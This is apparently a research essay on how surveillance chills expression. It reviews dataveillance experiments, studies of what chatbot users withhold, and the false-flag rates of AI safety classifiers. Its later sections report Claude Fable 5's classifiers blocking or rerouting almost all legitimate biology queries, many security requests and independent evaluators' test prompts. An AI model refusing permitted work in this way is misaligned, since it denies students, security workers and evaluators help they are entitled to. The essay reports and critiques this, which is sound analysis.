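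Each prompt consisted of a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating or health apps. Each time, participants were randomly shown either a version that mentioned dataveillance (70% chance) or one on the same topic that did not (30% chance). For example, one ordinary article covered a new abortion ban in some American states. The surveillance version described women deleting period-tracking apps for fear that their data could be used in connection with the ban. Participants believed that the study was about how people read news online.

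Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would feel sharing their opinion on the topic online. The researchers also asked whether they felt comfortable searching for sensitive information about it, and asked those who did to paste in a result with its link. Some topics also included a personal question, such as whether the participant had had a COVID vaccination, which participants could decline if they did not feel comfortable answering it online.

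### Comparing people with themselves

A within-person effect is a change in the same individual over time. A between-person effect is a difference between individuals, here between those who received many surveillance articles and those who received few.

The within-person effect and the difference between people's overall averages can point in opposite directions. Suppose one woman rates her comfort at 3.0 after ordinary articles and 2.8 after surveillance articles, while a more outgoing man rates his at 4.2 and 4.0. The within-person effect is a drop of 0.2 points for both. If she is randomly assigned 10 surveillance articles and he is assigned 16, their overall averages are about 2.9 and 4.0. Someone who compared only those averages would conclude that reading about surveillance makes people more comfortable.

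Festic and colleagues found these effects:

| Outcome | Same person, after a surveillance article | People who received only surveillance articles, compared with none (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort with sharing opinions (1 to 5) | 0.17 points lower | 0.42 points lower, not significant |
| Comfort with searching | Odds multiplied by 0.87 | 19 percentage points lower, significant |
| Comfort with disclosing personal information | Odds multiplied by 0.77 | 3 percentage points lower, not significant |

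All three within-person effects were statistically significant. The fall of 0.17 points is about half the 0.36-point gap in comfort between women and men.

The odds ratios of 0.87 and 0.77 are easy to misread as falls of 13% and 23% in the number of comfortable people. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If someone has an 80% chance of feeling comfortable searching, the odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Multiplying by 0.87 gives 3.48, and converting back gives

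3.48 / (1 + 3.48) = 77.7%.

The article therefore costs 2.3 percentage points. For disclosing, the same baseline would fall to 75.5%.

The loss is larger when the baseline is nearer 50%, as it probably was for searching. *Temporal Dynamics of Chilling Effects of Dataveillance* (Odermatt, Kappeler and colleagues, 2024), an early analysis of the same experiment, reports an average search score of 1.56 at the first prompt and 1.63 at the last. If 1 stood for uncomfortable and 2 for comfortable, about 60% of participants were comfortable. An odds ratio of 0.87 would lower 60% to 56.6%. The average change across the population would be somewhat smaller, because the likelihood of searching hardly changes for people who are almost certain to search or almost certain not to.

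The between-person results were mostly null, but they are weak evidence that repeated reminders have no lasting effect. People had a 70% chance of receiving a surveillance article at every prompt, so most received between 11 and 15, and the researchers were comparing people with similar exposure. The estimate for opinion sharing had a standard error of 0.26, larger than the whole within-person effect of 0.17, so this comparison would probably have missed that effect even if it had persisted in full. The significant result for searching is not strong evidence that the effect accumulates, because it was one of three tests and its p-value of 0.031 would not be significant after the usual correction for multiple tests.

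Festic and colleagues also estimate that the effect on opinion sharing varied from person to person, from about −0.50 to +0.17. If the effects follow a bell curve, roughly one person in six became no less comfortable sharing opinions after reading the surveillance articles. Some may have become more outspoken because of reactance, the urge to reassert a freedom that seems threatened.

Age, gender and education did not consistently affect how people reacted, although women, older people and the less educated were less comfortable sharing opinions and searching to begin with. The experiment did not look separately at people for whom a record might be especially dangerous, such as foreigners on visas.

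### A reminder that barely registered

To check that the articles worked as intended, the researchers asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "My every move is watched online". Average agreement was 3.69 out of 5 after ordinary articles and 3.77 after surveillance articles. When the researchers compared each participant with themselves and adjusted for changes over time, the difference fell to 0.04.

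Comfort with sharing opinions fell about four times as much as the feeling of being watched rose, which is hard to explain if that feeling was the only cause. Each extra point of it would have to lower comfort by more than four points, on a scale that spans only four. The articles probably affected people in some other way too. A story about women deleting period-tracking apps describes a specific harm, and a reader may become wary of discussing abortion without feeling any more watched. That would fit Schauer's account, in which people fear consequences, better than Penney's emphasis on observation. Alternatively, the questions may have measured a settled opinion about the internet and been poor at detecting a brief change in mood.

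Odermatt and colleagues also found that the sense of being watched rose from 3.53 to 3.80 over the six weeks. Comfort with voicing opinions rose too, from 2.45 to 2.88, which doesn't fit a simple theory of chilling effects. Participants may have grown used to the questions or recovered quickly from each article. Comfort with disclosing personal information declined over the same period. Every participant had a chance of being shown surveillance articles during the study, so the researchers cannot tell which of these changes the articles caused.

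For two topics, the approach of children online by sexual predators and household electricity use, the surveillance article did not make readers feel any more watched. Festic and colleagues excluded both and report results for the other 17. Excluding them is reasonable because the reminder did not work, but it could slightly favour a positive finding. If the people who read the surveillance version of a topic happened to be unusually relaxed, they would report feeling both less watched and more comfortable, and the exclusion would remove those cases. Excluding two topics out of 19 is unlikely to account for the whole effect.

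### Comfort and conduct

Most of the evidence concerns what people said they would feel comfortable doing, and nobody had to post an opinion. The search question came closer to measuring behaviour, because participants had to find something and paste a link. Those who declined to answer a personal question also withheld an actual answer, though only from researchers.

People's reports of how comfortable they feel could exaggerate the effect, because their answers have no consequences for them, but could also understate it. In the spring of 2024, Festic and colleagues held focus groups with 33 of the participants, some of whom said they held back less in the study than in daily life because they trusted the university. This is plausible but not strong evidence, because the moderators had shown participants their own results, and people who have just learned what a study is about may give answers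 that seem to fit it.

Reading about surveillance also differs from being monitored. Websites and phone companies collected participants' data whichever article they read, and neither article put anyone at new risk. The 0.17-point effect therefore comes from making people think more about surveillance. The experiment had no unmonitored group, so it couldn't measure the total effect of monitoring. That effect could be much larger if people stopped asking certain questions years ago, or close to zero on an ordinary day if they seldom think about surveillance without a reminder.

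### Reminders in a more dangerous place

In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) tested whether reminders of surveillance have a large effect in an authoritarian state, where danger might make them more powerful. He surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where the authorities monitor social media and target journalists and dissidents. He told some participants that the government might be able to access information about their online activity. He then asked participants whether they thought it was justified to protest for political change, to help Russia avoid sanctions, and for Russia to wage its war in Ukraine.

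About 31% of the people who received no reminder chose "prefer not to answer". The reminder raised that share by 3.3 percentage points, with the question about protest accounting for most of the increase. The article's regression table lists the effect as 0.003, but this is evidently a misprint, because the separate figures for the three questions average 3.2 points. Refusals did not rise for a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week, so the reminder had not simply made people less cooperative.

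The increase is close to the Swiss change in searching, although the danger was far greater in Kazakhstan. This may be because people there learn little new from a reminder. The most frightened may already have been among the 31%, or have refused to take the survey. A weak response to a reminder therefore doesn't prove that people have little fear.

Karpa found that refusals rose by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media, compared with 0.9 points among the rest. The foreign-media group may have understood the risks better, or they may simply have had more answers to withhold, since they were generally more willing to answer.

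A third group was told that encryption kept their answers confidential, but this assurance made no measurable difference. Karpa suggests that people react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it, and that the assurance may have been too similar to the standard instructions. Some respondents may not have believed it, a problem for any company that hopes to reassure its users with a notice.

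### Effects that an average can hide

Surveillance can change what people say even when an experiment finds no average change. Elizabeth Stoycheff, a journalism professor at Wayne State University, based *Under Surveillance* (2016) on the spiral of silence, the theory that people who believe they hold a minority view keep quiet for fear of isolation. She showed 255 participants an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State, according to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*.

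Most participants supported government surveillance or at least tolerated it. Under surveillance, those people spoke up more when they agreed with the majority and less when they did not. The abstract, which Schneier (2016) reprinted in *Mass Surveillance Silences Minority Opinions*, describes knowledge of surveillance and acceptance of it as moderators, meaning that they changed how strongly people responded to the climate of opinion. If speaking up rose by 5 points among people in the majority and fell by 5 points among an equal number in the minority, the average would stay the same while the discussion became more one-sided.

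People can conform more even when no government or punishment is involved. In *Sharing is daring*, Hermstrüwer and Dickert (2017) found that prominently offering people the option of consenting to share information made them comply more with social norms, though the only immediate risk was publication on a Google website. Both experiments support Penney's view of chilling as conformity, but they involved a real or imagined public, which a private chat with an assistant lacks.

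### Cookies, hidden signals and plain facts

The method of surveillance matters too. Strycharz and Segijn (2024), in *Ethical side-effect of dataveillance in advertising*, surveyed 334 people and ran an experiment with another 536 in the United States and the Netherlands. They compared ways of collecting data for advertising, including online profiling and watermarking, in which a phone app can detect an inaudible signal in broadcast sound. Watermarking accounted for most of the chilling effects. A phone that listens to the television is stranger and more intrusive than the tracking of web browsing, which many people are used to.

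The effects were also more common among Americans than among the Dutch. Stronger European privacy law may have reassured the Dutch, but the two countries differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the law's effect. Respondents to the researchers' companion survey, *Chilling Effects as a Result of Corporate Surveillance* (2024), reported increases as well as decreases in their media use, so people do not always respond to advertisers' surveillance by withdrawing.

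In *Cookies and content moderation* (2023), Stoycheff showed 540 Americans a website's privacy policy that mentioned either cookies, as a form of surveillance, or content moderation, as a form of censorship. Both caused negative feelings, but only the cookies had a chilling effect on political expression, so disliking a rule is evidently not enough to make people hold back. Adding a national security justification eased some of the fear but did not reduce the chilling effect. Stoycheff tested the two practices separately, whereas an AI company both reads some conversations and restricts what users may ask.

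Researchers also mean different things by "chilling effect". *Development and validation of the chilling effects in media scale* (2026) found that the effects of corporate and government surveillance only partly overlap, and that each has three components. A questionnaire written for one kind of surveillance may therefore miss some effects of the other.

An Austrian study provides the clearest contrast with the Swiss result. In *Is knowledge power?* (2024), Stubenvoll and Binder taught some of 500 mostly female students facts about data collection, and taught others both the facts and how to protect themselves. None of the lessons significantly changed the students' behaviour, as measured by their browser histories, and those who learned only the facts reported fewer chilling effects over time, according to the summary by Festic and colleagues.

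The lessons and the Swiss articles may have had different effects because learning exactly what a website records left students with less to guess at, while the articles told readers about a specific way in which data might hurt someone. If uncertainty strengthens chilling, as Penney argues, plain facts could weaken it even though they make people more aware of surveillance.

The Austrian study may also have been too small to detect an effect like the Swiss one. If each person makes a single decision, researchers need about 3,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 56.6%. Repeated measurements reduce that number, which is why the Swiss design could find a small effect with 827 people. Studies with a few hundred participants will often miss an effect of this size, and those that find it will tend to overestimate it. *The Role of Digital Communication Needs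 and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) also describes effects in this field as generally small.

A survey of 898 Swiss internet users by Daoust-Braun and colleagues only partly supports Schauer's cost-benefit reasoning. As he would predict, people who expected bad consequences from what they did online generally reported holding back more. He would also expect a strong need for information or conversation to counteract the fear, but the researchers found no sign that it did. They asked people about their general habits at one point in time, so they cannot rule out that someone who urgently needs a particular answer will ask for it anyway.

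### From one decision to many

A fall from 60% to 56.6% could mean that everyone skips an occasional question, or that about one in 18 of the people who used to ask stops entirely. In the second case, those who stop would bear all of the harm, and the average does not show who they are.

Small effects also add up for an individual. Suppose that a reminder lowers the chance of asking by 3.4 percentage points each time, and that someone makes 20 such decisions under its influence. If the decisions are independent, the chance that she drops at least one question because of the reminders is

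1 − (1 − 0.034)^20 = 50%.

The number of questions that people don't ask each year because of reminders is N × k × r × d, where N is the number of people, k is the number of sensitive questions each person considers asking in a year, r is the share they consider while a reminder is still affecting them, and d is the drop in the chance of asking. If 100 million people each consider 12 questions and the drop is 0.034, they would ask about 400,000 fewer questions a year if reminders affected 1% of those decisions, and about 20 million fewer if reminders affected half. Without reminders, they would ask 720 million.

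The experiments give an estimate of d but almost no evidence about r, because researchers usually measured the reaction within minutes of the reminder. Preibusch's finding that search behaviour soon recovered after the Snowden disclosures suggests that r is low when the reminder is a news story, but r could be much higher for someone who sees a monitoring warning every time they open a chat.

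## What users of AI assistants say and do

Researchers have begun asking users of AI assistants what they keep out of their chats and why. Interviews can show that someone dropped a question and what she was afraid of, but a few dozen interviews cannot show how common that is. Surveys can count such people, though they mostly measure attitudes and remembered behaviour. Experiments can identify causes, but only among the factors researchers choose to vary, which so far have seldom included anything close to safety monitoring.

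### Details left out

*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what people hold back. It draws on interviews with 18 people, most of them women, who had asked a general-purpose chatbot about sexual or reproductive health. Half lived in American states that ban abortion.

Fifteen of the 18 people had deliberately withheld something, such as their name, age or health details. Eleven of the 18 had given a chatbot personal information, including the dates of their periods, their symptoms and their hormone test results, so at least eight had done both.

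One participant, a woman in Tennessee, wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but did not, "because I didn't want to share that". This comes close to a chilling effect, but it is unclear from her remark whom she was worried about or whether she asked a doctor or used a search engine instead.

Other users still asked sensitive questions, but shared less information or tried to hide their identity. A woman in Texas would not give her age, location and cycle length together, and accepted that her general questions would get general answers. A participant in Virginia opened a separate account to ask about period cramps, and used a private browser window and a VPN, which hides a user's network address. These precautions would not have reduced the number of sensitive questions in a company's logs. The woman in Texas probably got worse answers because of hers, while the participant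 in Virginia lost only some time and convenience.

Fourteen participants had deleted chats, or said they would, out of embarrassment or concern about privacy. Only six reported having done it, some of them just to tidy up. Fifteen expected the company to keep copies of deleted chats.

Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, in *Hoovered up as a data point*, give a better idea of how common such precautions are. They surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly, and did not mention privacy when recruiting them. Only 27% had ever removed sensitive information from a prompt, and 31% had deleted their chat history. The 27% is far below the 15 in 18 that Kaleva and colleagues found, probably because the American interviews dealt with an intimate subject and lasted at least an hour. People answering a survey about chatbots in general may not remember small omissions, such as leaving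 their age out of a question.

Six of the British users said that prompts without personal details produced less relevant answers, and one complained of getting "too generic" replies after working hard not to share information. Others did not use chatbots for sensitive purposes. Many also felt that they had nothing to hide, or that they were safe as long as they left out anything personal.

### When the question is about abortion

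Most of the people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed accepted the privacy risks because the answers were useful. Fifteen felt comfortable or neutral about using chatbots for reproductive health in general. Abortion changed many of their minds:

| Where participants lived | Had used or would use a chatbot for abortion questions | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| States that ban abortion | 2 | 6, mainly because of legal risk |
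| States where abortion is legal | 5 | 4, because of legal risk or doubts about reliability |

The difference is in the direction expected from a chilling effect, but it is based on only 17 people. If the ten who would avoid chatbots had been distributed at random among the 17, six or more would have been in the ban states about 22% of the time. Most of the answers were also hypothetical, since few of these people had faced the choice.

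The participants' reasons are better evidence than the counts. Nine worried about government access or surveillance, and some imagined something much like a misuse classifier. A woman in Texas thought certain prompts might be "red flags" that, combined with her network address, would reveal that someone in Texas was looking up abortion. Another, in Tennessee, said people in such states should assume their data went "straight to the authorities" and that they could be arrested for searching.

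Reporting people who ask about abortion would go well beyond what the companies say they do. OpenAI's published policy on proactive referral concerns imminent harm to others, and nothing in it describes such reports. A warrant or subpoena is a more realistic threat, and six participants said the authorities could obtain chats that way. The participant in Virginia would not ask a chatbot about abortion, even though it is legal there, and cited past demands for data from period-tracking apps. People evidently carry over fears from other technologies, so an AI company's own record may have limited influence on them.

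Some people asked about abortion despite the risk. A participant in a state with a ban looked for nearby clinics on behalf of a friend and disclosed her own location. Another, in Ohio, where abortion is legal, described her bleeding during an abortion at home and asked when she should worry. If she had been too frightened to ask and had no one else to turn to, she could have missed a medical emergency. A figure for average use would not reflect how serious that loss was, because it would count her question the same as one about a recipe.

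All 18 people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed had already used a chatbot for reproductive health. The sample excluded anyone too worried to try one, which the researchers name as a limitation. The interviews probably understate how many people avoid chatbots, but they could not have given a percentage even if the sample had included those people.

### Lower use for several reasons

LGBTQ+ people may also be harmed more if someone exposes or misreads their chats. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, in August and September 2026 about 15 situations involving mental health, gender and sexual health, or relationships. It asked them to explain their answers in their own words.

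On average, LGBTQ+ respondents were 8.5 percentage points less likely to have used a chatbot in a given situation. The plausible range is wide, from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely, partly because the comparison group had only 13 people. The gap was about 10 points for relationships and for mental health, but 5.4 points for gender and sexual health. Fear of exposure would more likely produce the widest gap on questions about gender and sexuality, so other causes probably contributed. The estimates are too rough to rule out fear, however.

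The written answers support this reading. Some respondents preferred to talk to friends or family. Others thought chatbots too agreeable, worried about becoming mentally dependent on them, or disliked AI altogether. On the topic of relationships, several were concerned about someone else's privacy, and one felt that asking for advice about a partner would be "invading the other person's consent". Few of these people would return if a company ended human review.

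Privacy concerns made four respondents reluctant to tell a chatbot that they were LGBTQ+, and one of the four also withheld health information. One transgender man feared that the chatbot was "somehow hooked up to the government", which he said was trying to track transgender people. He called this "conspiracy stuff" but still tried not to leave a record. He used chatbots and was otherwise positive about them, so fear affected what he said about himself more than whether he asked for help.

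For other respondents, the chatbot was the more private choice. One asked a chatbot, while still in the closet, how their sexual orientation might change after a gender transition. A lesbian in a rural, religious area said she would be more comfortable asking a chatbot about being non-binary than asking the people around her. If people like these became afraid of monitoring, they would have fewer other places to ask than most users.

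### What people know, and what worries them

Many users know little about who can see their chats. In June 2026 DuckDuckGo's *Survey* asked 1,944 American adults about six facts, including that courts and the police can subpoena chats and that company employees can review them. Only 25% knew about subpoenas, and 43% knew none of the six. DuckDuckGo has a commercial interest in the result because it promotes its own chatbot service, Duck.ai, as private. It set quotas for age, gender and region but did not weight the answers. Low awareness is still plausible, since Malki and colleagues found that only 40% of the British users they studied had previously heard of company staff reading chats.

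Fear of subpoenas could deter at most about a quarter of sensitive questions if people reacted only to facts they knew and informed people were otherwise typical users. The share could be higher because people can fear monitoring without knowing how it works, as the woman who worried about red flags in Texas did. Ignorance can also make people too confident. About three-quarters of Malki's respondents expected a deleted chat history to disappear immediately and permanently, but Anthropic may keep a flagged chat for up to two years.

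Malki and colleagues also asked about specific threats separately, which most surveys do not. They described ten scenarios and had people rate their concern about each from 1 to 5. These are five of them:

| Scenario | Had heard of it before | Not at all concerned | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on chats | 76% | 47% | 9% |
| Company staff read a user's chats | 40% | 19% | 25% |
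| The authorities use someone's chats as evidence in a criminal investigation | 46% | 33% | 29% |
| Advertisers target a user on the basis of health questions | 39% | 8% | 52% |
| A cyberattack leaks chats along with names and email addresses | 52% | 2% | 63% |

Twice as many respondents were seriously concerned about a leak as about the police, which suggests that unease about chatbot privacy is not mainly about safety monitoring. The police scenario also divided respondents more than staff reading, with larger shares at both ends of the scale. Many may have pictured a criminal being caught, while others may have imagined themselves under suspicion. Average concern can therefore be low even when a minority is strongly afraid, and that minority matters most for a chilling effect.

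Neither scenario quite matches safety monitoring. The staff scenario does not mention a classifier, a ban or a report to the police, and the one about the authorities leaves unclear whether they demanded the chats or the company volunteered them. Malki and colleagues also measured concern but did not test whether people who worried about the police asked fewer questions.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which 300 American ChatGPT users each read 30 short descriptions of chats being shared. The descriptions varied randomly in seven features, including who received the chats, for what purpose and whether the user had consented. Participants rated how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them.

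People showed no detectable difference in concern between chats going to a government agency and chats going to a hospital. Concern was an estimated 0.7 points higher for the government agency on a 100-point scale, and the margin of error allows for an increase of up to about 3. Sharing chats to fight terrorism caused about as much concern as sharing them to improve the product. People objected more when nobody had told them about the collection, rating it about 4 points less appropriate than when they were asked for consent in advance.

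This is fairly good evidence that government access, described in the abstract, does not alarm the average user more than other sharing does. However, average concern was already 67 out of 100, and even giving users no notice changed the ratings only slightly. Participants may have objected to all sharing and paid little attention to the details, especially by the thirtieth description. Some of the randomly generated descriptions were also odd, such as a government agency using chats to personalise advertising. No description mentioned an arrest, so the experiment tested people's views on who should have their data without attaching any personal consequence.

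### Secrets people tell only a chatbot

Despite this caution, many users share personal information with chatbots. Tran and colleagues found that 82% of their respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT and about 27% had used it for mental health support. DuckDuckGo reports that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. The share was 56% among users who called themselves AI enthusiasts.

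Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. Almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and some had talked about grief or trauma. Most took no steps to protect their privacy during such conversations, and one participant said that an empathetic chatbot makes people let down their guard. Few thought the chatbot felt anything for them, and some found it easier to confide in for that reason, because they did not expect to be embarrassed in front of a computer program.

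These findings count strongly against the idea that monitoring has frightened most users into silence. They also suggest that people become less aware of monitoring during a conversation, even when they know that the company stores what they type. But Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had perceived empathy in a chatbot, all of whom used chatbots for therapy or companionship. People who found chatbots cold, or too risky to confide in, were unlikely to be in the sample.

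One of the 21 said he was less likely to share deeply personal details with ChatGPT because he assumed that conversations might be used for training and "might get read". He expected stronger protection from a chatbot designed for emotional support and would have told it more. He linked his restraint to a possible human reader more directly than most survey answers do, but he also mentioned training, so his remark doesn't show how much each concern mattered.

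People can disclose a lot to chatbots even when monitoring has a chilling effect. A man with ten private worries might tell his doctor about two, a monitored chatbot about six and an unmonitored chatbot about eight. A survey would correctly record that he tells a chatbot things he tells nobody else, even though monitoring stopped him from discussing two of his worries with it. Measuring the chilling effect requires comparing what people tell the same chatbot with and without monitoring, whereas DuckDuckGo's question compares the chatbot with other people.

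The same limitation applies to the gap that Tran and colleagues found between attitudes and behaviour, a version of the privacy paradox. Nearly half of their respondents had discussed health, but nobody asked them which health questions they had left out. Pew Research Center's *Mixed comfort levels sharing personal health information with chatbots* hints that they may have left some out. Among Americans who used chatbots for health in June 2026, 29% would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with one, 42% would be somewhat comfortable, and 26% would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable. The last group may be asking general questions, or sharing their own details despite their discomfort.

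### Sensitive topics and privacy warnings

If fear of exposure strongly affected people's choices, they would be less willing to use a chatbot for sensitive problems than for ordinary ones. Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs for health* with 1,388 adults from a representative Dutch panel. Each participant imagined having a less sensitive medical condition, such as anaemia, and a more sensitive one, such as an eating disorder. They imagined either chatting with a chatbot about the condition or having it summarise a letter.

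Participants' intention to use the chatbot averaged 2.83 out of 5 for the less sensitive conditions and 2.75 for the more sensitive ones. The 0.08-point difference is statistically significant in a sample this large but hardly matters in practice. Willingness to disclose personal information did not differ significantly. Intention to use a chatbot was about three times as strongly related to the benefits people saw in chatbots as to the risks, although the risks covered much more than privacy.

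This is by far the largest of the experiments on chatbot users and has the most representative sample, so its near-zero result deserves weight. It suggests that embarrassment about an illness does little to keep people away from chatbots. It is less informative about fear of the authorities. An eating disorder is stigmatised but not illegal, and people are unlikely to expect a police visit for asking about one, as they might for asking about abortion in Texas, drugs or violent thoughts. The participants were also imagining a condition that many of them had never had, and it is hard to imagine a worry about one's own medical record.

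For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) directly observed a very small sample of ten computing students as they used a replica of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a lease. The researchers had planted names, addresses and social security numbers in the documents, and did not reveal that the study was about privacy.

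In the first session, eight of the ten students gave no sign of thinking about privacy. In the second, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain personal details, and offered to remove, generalise or replace them. Eight students then disguised at least some of the details. Four began removing information by hand before the panel could flag it. The students still continued with the tasks, so the warning mainly changed what they shared.

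The study is weak evidence of how large the effect is or what causes it. Every student saw the panel in the second session, so practice or guessing the study's purpose could explain some of the change. The panel also made it easy to hide information, which a notice that staff may read flagged chats would not do. Most importantly, the students were completing set tasks with invented data, so they had little chance to decide that a question was too dangerous to ask. Their behaviour does show that people may think little about privacy until something on the screen reminds them.

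One student stopped disguising details after he switched off model training and the chatbot's memory, because he trusted the company to keep its promise. Such settings generally leave safety monitoring in place, so they can falsely reassure users about monitoring and lead them to hold back less than their actual exposure would justify.

### Fear of monitoring on its own

None of these nine studies measures how safety monitoring or police referral, separately from other privacy fears, affects what users ask. Malki and colleagues came closest to separating these fears, but they recorded only how concerned people were. Tran and colleagues randomly varied who received the chats, but they also measured only attitudes. Kaleva and colleagues recorded people avoiding questions and giving legal reasons, but mostly in response to hypothetical questions and without an unmonitored comparison group. None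 of the nine studies examined how a mistaken ban changes what a person asks afterwards.

No one has yet run an experiment that varies what people believe about flags, human review or referral, keeps training, advertising and security unchanged, and then observes what they ask. Without one, safety monitoring could account for anywhere from almost none to most of the questions people withhold. The British ratings make a small share more likely for the average user, while the abortion interviews make a large share plausible for people who fear prosecution.

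The timing of the research adds to the uncertainty. Researchers had collected the data for all nine studies by the end of September 2026, when the Florida woman's arrest had barely become news. Nezhad and colleagues finished their sessions before OpenAI's August 2025 post about police referral. When Kaleva and colleagues asked about government access, the participant in Virginia replied that "we haven't really seen a case like that yet" and wondered whether ChatGPT's makers would hand over information willingly. A participant asked the same question after the Florida arrest could point to at least one case.

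## How often lawful users are flagged, refused or banned

Users have more reason to fear being misread when companies misread lawful conversations more often. Published figures only partly show how often this happens, and they are easy to misinterpret because each has a different denominator. Serious violence is so rare that even a very accurate classifier will flag mostly harmless people.

### Searching for one user in 100,000

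Suppose an assistant has 1.2 billion users, and 1 in 100,000 of them, or 12,000 people, is planning serious violence. If a classifier flags 90% of those people and 0.1% of everyone else, it flags 10,800 people who are planning serious violence and about 1.2 million who are not. Under 1% of the flagged users are then planning serious violence.

In general, the share of flagged users who are planning violence is

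v × s / (v × s + (1 − v) × f),

where v is the share of all users who are planning violence, s the share of them that the classifier catches, and f the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags. A classifier that caught every dangerous user would raise the result only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false flags to a tenth, or 0.01% of lawful users, would raise it to about 8%.

A company can improve the odds by checking each flag before acting on it. Suppose a second classifier looks only at the flagged users, and keeps 90% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the lawful ones. Human reviewers then confirm 90% of the remaining dangerous users and, by mistake, 5% of the remaining lawful ones:

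| Users remaining | Planning violence | Lawful | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 12,000 | 1.2 billion | 0.001% |
| After the first classifier | 10,800 | 1.2 million | 0.9% |
| After the second classifier | 9,720 | 24,000 | 29% |
| After human review | 8,748 | 1,200 | 88% |

In the end, only one lawful user in a million would face action, but reviewers would have read the chats of 24,000. The extra checks would also raise the number of dangerous users the company misses from 1,200 to 3,252.

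This improvement depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes. Both may flag a novelist's murder scene as a plan. If the second classifier also flagged half of the lawful users flagged by the first, instead of 2%, reviewers would have to read the chats of about 610,000 people. With the same 5% error rate, they would wrongly confirm about 30,000 lawful users as dangerous, more than three times the number of dangerous users.

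It also matters whether 0.1% is the chance of a false flag per user or per conversation. If it is per conversation and the mistakes are independent, someone who has 300 conversations a year has a 26% chance of being falsely flagged at least once that year.

All the rates in the table are invented. OpenAI made 200-odd police referrals in a quarter, far fewer than the roughly 10,000 people whom reviewers confirm in the table. Either OpenAI's standard for referral is much stricter, or far fewer of its users are planning violence.

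### Blocks on biology questions

Anthropic has published some figures for biology and cybersecurity, where its classifiers act during the conversation. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the system sends the request to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic calls this a fallback. At launch, it said that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. Fortune (2026) reported the equivalent figure, that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable's own responses.

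Both percentages are shares of all sessions, and most sessions presumably had nothing to do with pathogens or hacking. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 sessions concern biology, and the classifiers interrupt 38 of those and 2 of the others. The overall rate would be 4%, but a biology student would get a fallback in 95% of biology sessions.

Fable's launch was probably close to this example. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, rather than delay the release by weeks or months. In Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a company spokesperson called the safeguards "overly conservative" and said this was necessary for a safe launch.

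*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 also refused some test prompts from several independent organisations or passed them to the weaker model, so the organisations could not fully evaluate it. The fallback rate varied by test and reached 100% on ProgramBench. These evaluators were doing lawful work, so the safeguards hindered some legitimate users. But their prompts are not typical of what most people ask, so the rates do not apply to ordinary users.

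On 7 August, Anthropic announced that a retrained classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The reduction should be largest for health and educational questions, such as how to interpret a lab result. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version in September, applies the 85% figure more narrowly to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

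In either version, 85% is a reduction, not an error rate. If the original classifier stopped 95 of every 100 elementary questions, the new one would still stop about 14. If the original stopped only 20, the new one would stop 3. Anthropic's description of "almost all" biology queries makes a high starting rate more likely, so a noticeable share of harmless questions may still have triggered a fallback in September.

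### Blocks on security work

Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards became stricter, then more lenient. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a new classifier on 30 June and acknowledged that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. With Fable 5.1, the company reported 60% fewer false positives and told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session.

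Those two claims cover different things, because interventions include those on requests that Anthropic means to block. Part of the improvement also came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. The change helps security workers, but it does not make a classifier better at telling defenders from attackers. According to Anthropic, the safeguards on Fable 5.1 were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, another Claude model.

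### Mistakes that a company makes on purpose

Many of these blocks happen because Anthropic sets its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably benign, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards than for any earlier launch.

A company should intervene when the chance that a conversation is dangerous exceeds W / (W + H), where W is the harm of wrongly stopping a lawful conversation and H is the harm of letting a dangerous one through. A wide safety margin therefore makes sense when W is small relative to H. Rerouting a request to another model does the user little harm, because that model still answers. If that harm is valued at $1 and the harm of a missed dangerous request at $9,999, the company should reroute any request with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous.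 If the harm of a mistaken ban is valued at $1,000, the threshold for a ban is about 9%. A classifier that is suitably cautious for rerouting requests is therefore a poor basis for closing accounts.

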